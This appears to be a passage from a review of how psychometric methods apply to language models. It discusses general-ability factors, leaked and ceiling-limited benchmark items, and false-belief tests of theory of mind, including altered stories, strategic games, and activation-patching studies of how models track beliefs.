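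If the general factor in language models had the same structure as the human one, we would expect to find beneath it the narrower abilities that psychologists group there in people. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of these, reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing, but the fit produced negative variances, which are impossible. A simpler structure, with the general factor and a single factor combining knowledge and reading, fitted acceptably after they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

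They called what they found "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, and left open whether it reflects learned expertise. Psychologists also disagree about what causes the general factor in people. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which other tests also use. Others think developing one ability helps others develop. So even in people, a general factor may summarise scores without being a single ability that causes them.

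None of these three factor analyses included people who had taken the same tests. To claim that the factor is the same in people and models, researchers would need to give both groups the same tests and compare the loadings, preferably using models of similar size and release date.

### Different difficulties on the same ability tests

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models on three other tests, adapted from ones psychologists use to study particular mental abilities. In the first, the respondent completes a grid of patterns. In the second, the respondent searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening a box without good reason. In the third, the respondent sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ten models took part, but only 11 people did the box and card tests.

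The models did better on text versions of the tests than on image versions, but people did better on the image version of the pattern test. Nine people averaged about 43% on the text version, which used strings of symbols, while an earlier study reported 81.4% for people on the image version. This comparison is rough because the two versions had different items and participants.

The box test gives a clearer picture because the researchers could separate remembering earlier moves from using that information. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard image version. In one comparison, adding a written description of the image raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. People lost points mainly because they forgot, while the models struggled to use information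 they had been given, so a low score probably has a different cause in each group. The model version also tests memory much less, because the models can look up their earlier moves in the record.

### Leaked questions

Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of the newer chatbots' high scores may come from questions the models had already seen during training, and that this could produce false signs of DIF in the chatbots' favour.

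Leaks would also weaken the relationship between human and model difficulty, because a memorised answer is no harder for a model to give when people find the question difficult. The medical licensing questions show this weak relationship. But a model that had read many medical textbooks might know rare diseases about as well as common ones, which could produce the same result, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether a model has memorised the answers or has wide knowledge.

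Questions written after the model's training ended offer a better test. Suppose students get 60% right on both an old exam and a new one, while the model gets 90% on the old exam and 78% on the new one. The drop of 12 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the leak raised the model's score. Even though students score the same on both exams, the estimate depends on the exams covering similar material, because questions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for models.

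Leaked questions could also strengthen the general factor. If some developers' training text contains more old test questions than others', their models will score higher on many tests. Removing the effect of release date wouldn't correct for this, since models released in the same month may have been trained on very different amounts of test material.

### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-5 got between 92% and 98% of the questions right in each of the four sets that Li and colleagues used, and developers have released stronger models since. High scores make item-by-item comparison difficult. On three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models were right, so the estimated difficulty for models depended on at most two mistakes. Some of the mismatch with human difficulty, including the correlation of 0.13, may therefore be noise.

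Ceiling effects can also weaken the general factor. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated once leading models score above 90%, because the remaining differences are too small to be informative. Some of the decline he found in the general factor may have come from saturation rather than specialisation.

A perfect score gives only a rough lower limit on even one language model's ability. Under the Rasch model, a respondent whose ability is 3 units above the difficulty of every question has a 14% chance of getting all 40 right. The chance is 76% at 5 units and 96% at 7. There is no best estimate of ability because the chance of a perfect score keeps rising as ability increases.

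Harder exams would separate the strongest models, but most people would be guessing, so their answers would contain little information about difficulty. Smaller or older models still make enough mistakes on ordinary exams for a comparison with students, but those mistakes may not resemble the ones made by the models people now use.

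## False-belief tests: altered stories and live games

Strong models also get nearly every standard false-belief story right, which leaves little to compare. Researchers have therefore altered the stories, or put models in games where the models must act on what another player believes.

### What the task showed in children

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 with a story about a boy named Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out playing. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi had left the chocolate, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Later studies found that scores stay fairly stable when children are retested and correlate with social skills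 such as detecting lies. This is good evidence for using the task to compare young children, but it doesn't cover adults, who nearly all pass, or language models.

In 2000, the psychologists Paul Bloom and Tim German gave two reasons for abandoning the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind. The first is that passing also requires other abilities. A child has to follow the story, remember both locations and understand the question, and three-year-olds do badly on similar questions about an out-of-date photograph, which don't involve beliefs. The second is that a child can fail the task and still have some theory of mind. Two-year-olds who would fail it already understand that people have goals and desires.

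In children, both are mostly reasons not to read too much into a failure, but researchers who test models worry more about reading too much into a pass. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, point out that a person has to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is. A model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside, which would make the same story easier for it.

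### Early passes and trivial alterations

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

Kosinski argued that researchers must either accept that such models have theory of mind or reconsider the tests they use on people. Ullman (2023) rejected this choice in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He argued that a test can be valid for people but not for machines, because when we judge whether someone has theory of mind, we can also consider how they are likely to be reaching their answers. He then changed the stories so that the usual answer was wrong. The last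 row of the table comes from a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 97% |
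| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. The comparison is persuasive for the question about Mark, which is no harder than the usual question about John. It is less persuasive for changes that add a step, because many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

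For the version of his study published in 2024, Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised these particular stories, since the wording was new, but the plots were still familiar. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, therefore asked for tasks with radically different patterns. They also suggested that a model which infers a false belief even when the container is transparent has probably had explicit training on such tasks.

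In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models would get wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting stories was as low as 9%. Because the program selected stories for their difficulty, this figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would fail on ordinary ones.

### A battery with human controls

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people on five kinds of test. People and all three models scored near the maximum on false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, interpreting hints and explaining characters' behaviour in the Strange Stories, but worse at understanding social blunders.

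In one of the blunder stories, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The respondent has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to such questions is always no. GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, while Llama 2 scored almost perfectly, better than people did.

Further tests reversed this impression. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. They then wrote new stories in which the remark suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge or was neutral. GPT-4's answers differed across all three versions, as people's did. Llama 2 did not distinguish neutral remarks from those that suggested knowledge, so its high score may have come largely from a bias towards attributing ignorance. A test on which "no" is always right has the same weakness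 as a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items.

### One altered story, three explanations

In another story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The answer is jam if the container is opaque, because that is what she thinks she has found, and ice cream if it is transparent.

There are at least three explanations for why a model might still choose jam:

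- It relies on a familiar plot, in which the character always believes the label.
- It lacks physical knowledge, and doesn't connect a transparent container with being able to see inside.
- It doesn't track beliefs, so that what Anna sees makes no difference to what it takes her to know.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate such explanations by adding one piece of information at a time. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version. Guessing between the two foods would be correct 50% of the time.

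| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
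| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

With the plain transparent container, both models scored well below chance, systematically giving the answer that fits an opaque container. Their familiarity with the usual plot could explain this.

GPT-4's rise to 90% is harder to explain by the plot alone because, as Pi and colleagues point out, their additions made the stories no more similar to the standard ones. GPT-4 got only 27% right on the equally long version in which Anna recognises what the label says. That is evidence against the possibility that the extra sentence weakened the label's influence just by putting more words between the label and the question.

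The physical explanation is poorly supported in its simplest form, because stating that anyone can see inside made no difference. Keller and Eisenmann nevertheless cite these results as evidence that the errors come mostly from models' limited knowledge of the world, not from a failure to represent beliefs. The biggest improvement came from saying that Anna recognised the contents, which is a fact about her mind. Working out what somebody knows from what they can see is a large part of what the task is supposed to measure, and Pi and colleagues accept that a respondent with a robust theory of mind should be able to do it.

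The 90% is therefore weaker evidence of belief tracking than it looks. Once the story says that Anna recognised the ice cream, the model only has to connect her knowledge with her delight. GPT-4 could evidently use a fact about Anna's mind when the story stated it, but usually failed to infer that fact from the scene. The version with "visualises" falls between these cases, perhaps because the word partly implies that she knows what is inside.

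The wording of the question also affects the answer. In Ullman's transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate when asked what Sam believed, but popcorn (58% to 36%) when asked what she loved eating. An accidental extra space in the prompt changed the second answer to chocolate, so one wrong answer from such a model does not establish what it can do.

### People fail some altered stories too

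Ullman chose alterations that shouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption by giving 757 people one altered story each. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half the alterations.

These adults presumably had theory of mind, so a wrong answer to an altered story can't by itself show that a respondent lacks it. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had followed the familiar script or had overlooked the physical change. Some may have been reading quickly, and the wording may also have misled them. Ullman's version with a transparent box still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a hurried reader could take to mean that he doesn't know where the cat is.

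The human failures also weaken Pang and colleagues' proposal. If adults infer false beliefs that the story rules out, a model that does the same needn't have had special training. A stronger comparison would match people and models by their performance on the standard stories, then examine each alteration separately, as in an analysis of differential item functioning. An alteration that models fail much more often than people do would be better evidence of a different process than one that both fail.

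All these experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier. For those models, answering the standard story correctly was a poor predictor of how they would respond to a slightly different one. The experiments don't show whether current models make the same mistakes.

### Forty-one models and the statistics of language

A good test also needs stories in which the character's belief is true, because otherwise a respondent could pass by always naming the object's original location. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In half the versions the character sees another person move the object, and in the other half the character is absent during the move. The researchers measured whether each of 41 open-weight models gave a higher probability to the old location or the new one. They compared the results with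 answers from 613 people, who each read one story.

Fourteen of the models, about a third, were significantly more likely to name the new location when the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that a model would get by always naming the same location. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters, though the best models were only about half the size of the largest.

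Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 models and scored the false-belief and true-belief stories separately. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. Part of the apparent improvement with size may therefore be a growing tendency to treat any character's belief as false. This tendency can't explain all of the improvement, since a model that only became more likely to answer with the old location would lose roughly as much on true-belief stories as it gained on false-belief ones.

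The verb "thinks" contributes to this tendency. Models named the old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Speakers tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it is uncertain or false, so models could have learned the association from ordinary text. Trott and colleagues found the same tendency in people, with a size near the middle of the range for models.

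They also asked whether the statistics of language could explain how people respond to the character's knowledge. As *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains, if a language model's probabilities fully predicted people's answers, exposure to language might in principle be enough to produce human performance. If also knowing whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions, people would seem to be using something else, such as non-linguistic experience or an innate ability.

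It helped regardless of which of the 41 models supplied the probabilities. The most predictive model accounted for 26% of the variation between passages in how people answered. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics account for some sensitivity to beliefs but not the full human effect.

This conclusion depends on how well these models capture what text can teach. If human answers followed from language statistics but a model measured those statistics imprecisely, knowing what the character saw would still improve the prediction by making up for the model's errors. A better model trained only on text might leave less unexplained. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because developers don't disclose enough about their training for a clean test of this theory.

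### Acting on what a teammate believes

In everyday life, people have to notice when a colleague has missed something and decide whether to speak up, but they rarely have to report what someone believes. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a text game around such decisions and tested 28 models and ten people.

In one turn, the player's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. An opponent moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The teammate must then say what is in the bag. A right answer earns the team a point, and telling the teammate about the ball loses half a point, so the player should tell. If the teammate already had the right answer, the player should pass to keep the half point.

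Without written reasoning, models released before GPT-5 did no better than chance, but some newer ones did as well as people at judging what other players knew. When models could write out their reasoning first, the best were nearly perfect. The ten people came from online groups about AI alignment, and Ackerman uses their results only to show that the game is clear and playable.

Ackerman then gave the more successful models control tests without written reasoning. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were asked directly what a mistaken teammate believed, and they were right 99.7% of the time. On the matching action task, accuracy was only 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

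Those two figures don't directly compare saying with doing, because the question concerned only teammates with false beliefs, while the action task also included teammates who were right. Models' most common error was telling a teammate something unnecessarily. If they had told every mistaken teammate, a score of 64.3% would mean they correctly passed in only about 29% of the other cases. When Ackerman compared questions and actions about whether a teammate was up to date, the gap was smaller, at 95.0% against 89.3%.

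But a habit of telling doesn't explain all the errors. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, accuracy on the action task rose to 97.4%. The models could therefore follow the rules and hold back when the beliefs were listed for them. They did badly when they had to work out the beliefs from the story and use them in the same step.

There is also some evidence that the successful models were tracking beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to the story had little consistent effect on their accuracy, but adding changes in what the players knew or believed lowered it. A model that matched the story to a familiar plot might have had trouble with both kinds of addition.

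Without written reasoning, no model was clearly better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. If the player had left the room while others stayed, the correct move was to ask a teammate what was in the container, but models tended to act as though the contents could not have changed. The ten people did about as well on this task as on the others, and so did some recent models when they could reason in writing.

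Earlier studies also found weaknesses when models had to act. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) ran 200 simulated scenes with GPT-4o-mini. In one, a character asks another to open a window with a broken handle, and the right response depends on who knows about the handle. The model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that agent). They found that models which predicted a partner's behaviour well could still respond badly over repeated rounds of a game, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. A story with a question at the end doesn't test functional theory of mind, which a chatbot needs to work with people.

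### Two games against an adaptive opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of people and models in such games. It covers 251 people and 2,099 model "agents", which were repeated runs of four models.

In the first game, the respondent played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. The researchers tested three of the models both with an ordinary prompt and with an instruction to predict the employer's choice before acting.

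| Respondents | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from people. Sohail and colleagues say that the instruction improved performance by making the models reason more about the opponent. This is doubtful for Gemini and DeepSeek, which earned much more with the instruction but predicted the employer no better than a coin toss. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds, a pattern that a learning employer can easily exploit. The instruction may have helped mainly by making DeepSeek's choices more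 varied.

In the second game, people and models played rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. For the models, letters replaced the names of the moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level, and its scores rose as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell.

The conditions favoured GPT-5. People had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 could reason at length and saw the last ten rounds in every prompt. The results show that it can play these games very well, but they don't show that it understands opponents better than a person would with the same time and information.

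### Whether people and GPT-5 played in the same way

Equal scores can come from different strategies, so Sohail and colleagues fitted several cognitive models (equations that predict each choice from earlier rounds) to the choices. In a simple one, the player repeats whatever has worked before. In another, the player estimates what the opponent tends to do. In a third, called influence play, the player also estimates how the player's own choices will change the opponent's behaviour.

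In the employee game, the influence play model fitted both people's and GPT-5's choices best. But when the researchers used the fitted model to simulate new games, it reproduced people's behaviour more closely than GPT-5's. Simulated people changed their choice in 48% of rounds and real people in 46%, while the simulated GPT-5 changed its choice in 43% and the real GPT-5 in 53%.

In rock-paper-scissors, a cognitive model that continually revises its estimate of the opponent's sophistication fitted people best, while a simpler model of strategic reasoning fitted GPT-5 best. This isn't strong evidence that people and GPT-5 use different processes, because the first model fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well before it was penalized for its greater complexity. The first model also fitted DeepSeek best, although DeepSeek scored much worse than people, so the same cognitive model can best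 fit two groups with very different skill.

People with a higher fitted weight for their influence on the employer changed their choices more often and earned more. These relationships were much weaker within the language models. Sohail and colleagues suggest this is because runs of one model hardly differ, which is also a problem for factor analysis.

### One ability or several

If false-belief stories and games measure the same ability, respondents who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Recent models that write out their reasoning do well on both, but this is weak evidence of a shared ability because newer models do better on nearly every test. Researchers would need to check whether, among models of similar general ability, results on altered stories predict how well they play the games.

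A gap between stories and games doesn't prove two separate abilities either. In Ackerman's game, written reasoning or a list of the players' beliefs removed much of the gap, which suggests that models could understand beliefs but had trouble using them without intermediate steps. Recognising one's own ignorance looks more like a separate ability. Among models without written reasoning, scores on that task were unrelated to scores on any of the other tasks, which generally correlated with one another.

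People's scores on two popular tests of theory of mind barely correlate, so the term may not describe a single ability even in people. To find out whether models differ, researchers would have to give the same stories and games to many people and many distinct models, with equal access to notes and time to think. Weak correlations between the models' scores would then be evidence that the tests measure something different in models only if people's scores on the same tests did correlate.

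## False-belief tests: how models reach the answer

Altered stories and games leave it unclear how a model reaches its answers, because different processes can produce the same answer. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can inspect its calculations and change them partway through to see whether the answer changes. They can't intervene in a person's thinking nearly as precisely.

### Swapping parts of a calculation

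A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer has parts called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. If one answer's lead over another grows by 1 logit, the odds of the model producing it rather than the other rise by a factor of about 2.7.

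In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to stories about two people who each fill a container with a drink. In one story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. When asked what Carla believes her cup contains, Llama 3 70B answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and pours tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the run on the first.

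Copying activations from after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers changed the answer to "tea", so the model had retrieved the drink itself by then. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both prompts. Beer is the first drink in the first story, so these activations must have represented something like "the first drink" rather than "tea".

Prakash and colleagues describe a process they call a lookback. The model marks the order in which people, containers and drinks appear, and stores the marks for a person and a container alongside the matching drink. When a question mentions that person and container, the model uses their marks to find the drink. Nobody in these simple stories has a false belief, since each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about its contents.

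### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether a model handles a belief that has become false with the same attention heads it uses for an outdated photograph or a copied list in Python code. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Task | Outdated version | Up-to-date version | Question |
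|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then leaves. | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck, then Bob moves it. | Bob moves the truck, then the photographer takes the picture. | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | The program copies a list, then changes the original. | The program gives a list a second name, then changes the list. | What does the copy, or the list under its second name, contain? |

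In Python, a copied list keeps its old contents when the original changes. If a second name refers to the original list instead, the change shows up under both names.

To find attention heads that respond to whether a belief is outdated, the researchers needed pairs of stories with the same answer. In one story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. In both, she will look for it on Elm Avenue. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. If a head carried only the answer, copying its output would change nothing. If it carried the information that her belief was outdated, copying its output should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the second story.

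The heads with the largest effects in this experiment were in layers 29 to 35. The researchers then used pairs in which the answer changed but Alice's belief was outdated in both stories or in neither, and the largest effects were in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. When the answer and whether the belief was outdated both changed, adding the two sets together predicted the effects very closely (0.98). Sahin and colleagues concluded that one group of heads detects when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer.

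The divergence patterns were similar across the three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between belief and photograph, 0.87 between belief and code, and 0.85 between photograph and code. Most heads have little effect on any of the tasks, so these figures depend largely on a few dozen heads. In the belief task, 49 heads had significant effects, compared with 19 in the photograph task. Some heads may therefore matter only for beliefs, although the threshold for significance was also higher in the photograph task.

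The same heads could still send different signals in different tasks. To check this, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the output of 22 divergence heads between outdated and up-to-date prompts. They then added this difference, which they call a direction, to the heads' output on other prompts. On belief prompts, directions taken from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits compared with random directions of the same size. Directions taken from beliefs shifted it by 20.9 and those from code by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

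| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph signal can fully replace the belief signal, but the belief signal is a poor replacement for the code signal. The belief and code signals are therefore less interchangeable than their correlation of 0.87 suggests.

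These results are evidence against the idea that the model only recognises a familiar plot, since a few lines of Python have no plot. The meaning of the shared signal is less certain. In the stories, the outdated answer was always the first location mentioned, so the heads might have been tracking position in the text. The researchers tested this with Python programs that kept the answer at the same position, and the heads still affected the answer about as strongly. In all three tasks, though, the outdated value also comes before its replacement, so a signal that meant only "use the earlier value" would fit most of the results too.

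The signal also doesn't determine the answer by itself. Adding it to true-belief prompts just before the last retrieval heads cut accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while adding a random direction cut it to 85.8%. Subtracting the signal from false-belief prompts reduced the right answer's lead by 13.5 logits on average, but the right answer nearly always kept its lead, and accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%.

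### A brain region that responds to beliefs

Brain scans have suggested that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned adults while they read about false beliefs and outdated photographs. In seven people, they first used other stories to locate the relevant part of the temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. The signal there rose by 1.6% for beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. People took slightly longer over the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so the belief questions weren't simply harder. Physical descriptions of people produced no more activity than descriptions of objects.

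The slower answers may support a different explanation. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, argue that photograph stories demand a lot of working memory, and that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls as those demands rise. Activity there might then be higher for belief stories only because photograph stories suppress it.

Another objection, from Jason Mitchell, is that a similar region is active when people redirect their attention in nonsocial tasks. But redirecting attention can't alone explain the difference. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* notes that both kinds of story require people to turn from the current situation to an outdated one, which should activate the region equally.

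More detailed scans suggest that the region has several parts. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (*Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, 2009) found that the peaks of activity for beliefs and for attention were 6 to 10 millimetres apart. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (*Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, 2016) found one part that was active in all five of their tasks and others that were specific to beliefs or to attention. (Webb also co-wrote the study of beliefs, photographs and Python.) People may therefore use both general and specialised mechanisms, and the contrast with models may be less sharp than it first seems.

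The two kinds of study also look for different things. Saxe and Kanwisher compared beliefs with photographs, and the region they found also responded to stories about people acting on true beliefs. Sahin and colleagues found their divergence heads by comparing false beliefs with true ones. If a model component were equally active whenever a story described someone's beliefs, true or false, copying its output from a false-belief story into a true-belief one would change very little, so the experiment would miss it. Sahin and colleagues accept that the model may have belief-specific circuits that they didn't find.

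To look for circuits specialized for reasoning about beliefs, researchers could disable parts of a model and see whether it gets worse at belief questions but not photograph questions. The 2003 scans didn't settle the question for people either. In *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, Saxe (2006) wrote that it was still controversial whether passing a false-belief test depends on a special mechanism for reasoning about other minds.

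### Keeping beliefs apart from facts

Two other studies support the idea of shared machinery. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a search procedure to find a small set of directions in a model's activations that changed its answer when swapped between prompts. At the word for the colour, the directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much control over answers about reality. The model therefore seems to store both colours in the same way.

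The difference appeared at the end of the question, where one set of directions selected the believed colour and another the real one. A search like this can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, even though altering them changes the answer. Steele and colleagues checked for this by removing the directions from ordinary runs. Removing the belief directions cut OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

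In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether the selection works differently for beliefs than for other departures from reality, such as what colour a flower is in a painting, was yesterday, or would be "if things were different". They found that it mostly works the same way. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, directions trained on one type of context scored 0.71 to 0.89 on the others in three models, and beliefs did not stand out.

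However, the texts in the companion study stated the character's belief outright, so the models didn't have to infer it from what the character had seen. The three models had only about 3 billion parameters each, and the researchers had found in their first paper that models of this size, including one of the three, could not reliably make that inference. The companion study therefore shows shared machinery for reporting beliefs, but not for inferring them.

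Inferring a belief from what somebody saw is the part of the task that most resembles theory of mind. In the first study, models with 7 billion parameters or more could make this inference, and changing which event the character saw changed the answer about 99% of the time. Steele and colleagues did not locate this step inside the models, but Prakash and colleagues had found part of it. When told that Bob can observe Carla, Llama 3 70B forms a marker for that relationship in layers 10 to 23. When a question concerns Bob's beliefs, the model uses the marker to retrieve information about Carla.

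This is the best candidate in these studies for a step that is specific to minds. Researchers could test whether it is by replacing Bob with a security camera that can or can't record what Carla does. If the same activations controlled the answer about the recording, this step would be general too.

### How the ability develops during training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested models throughout training on the same 192 passages as Trott and colleagues. OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance late in the stage when they learned to predict text. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not make similar progress, nor did the Pythia models, even at 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models were trained on less than a tenth as much text. Success therefore required both a large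 enough model and far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it did well on questions about beliefs. Rivière and colleagues find this order encouraging, because reasoning about a false belief should depend on knowing the facts. But the order is only weak evidence that the test is valid, since a model will usually learn to answer easy questions before hard ones, whatever the questions measure.

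The model's mistakes are more informative. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. When the prompt ended with what Marta "thinks", the model tended to favour the garage, although she had moved the wine herself. This preference was stronger when David had missed the move, as if his false belief had affected the model's answer about Marta. The model was also bad at identifying who had put the object in its first location.

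A divergence signal that didn't specify whose belief was outdated could produce this kind of error. Sahin and colleagues' prompts asked about only one person's belief in each story, so they couldn't have revealed such an error. The connection is speculative because the two studies used different models, and the lookbacks in Llama 3 70B link each drink to a particular person. Larger models may therefore have a better way of separating people's beliefs.

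### What shared machinery means for the test

If a model passes with a general method for telling old information from new, the false-belief test doesn't isolate a social ability, and a pass is poor evidence that the model can work out what people want or intend. Bloom and German made a similar point about children, who also need memory and language to pass. But children's scores correlate with other social skills, which gives psychologists a reason to use the test anyway. Researchers could run an equivalent check on models by testing whether false-belief scores predict their social behaviour better than scores on photograph or Python questions do.

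Someone who defines the construct by its function can reply that the method doesn't matter. If reasoning about beliefs means working out what people will do from what they have seen, a model can do it with parts that also handle photographs and code. Answering correctly requires keeping outdated information separate from current information, so it isn't surprising that models have parts that do this. People also use general-purpose memory to follow Sally's story, and that doesn't mean they aren't reasoning about her.

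This reply is right that shared parts don't disqualify a model, but the function also has to work beyond the standard story. The studies of mechanism suggest where a model might fail. A signal that distinguishes only "old" from "current" is enough for the Sally story, but not for one in which two people leave at different times and so have different outdated beliefs, or one in which someone is told that the marble is in a place where it has never been. A model that reliably handles such cases must be using something more. Sahin and colleagues name several of them as future work, including stories with more than two possible answers, false messages, and beliefs about other people's beliefs.

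It is too early to say how widely the results apply. Sahin and colleagues tested two models, but used only one for the steering experiments and for comparing the heads' effects in stories and code. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and outside researchers can't patch commercial models whose parameters are secret. The patching experiments also measured the first word of an immediate answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can first list who saw what, and might then reach the answer differently.
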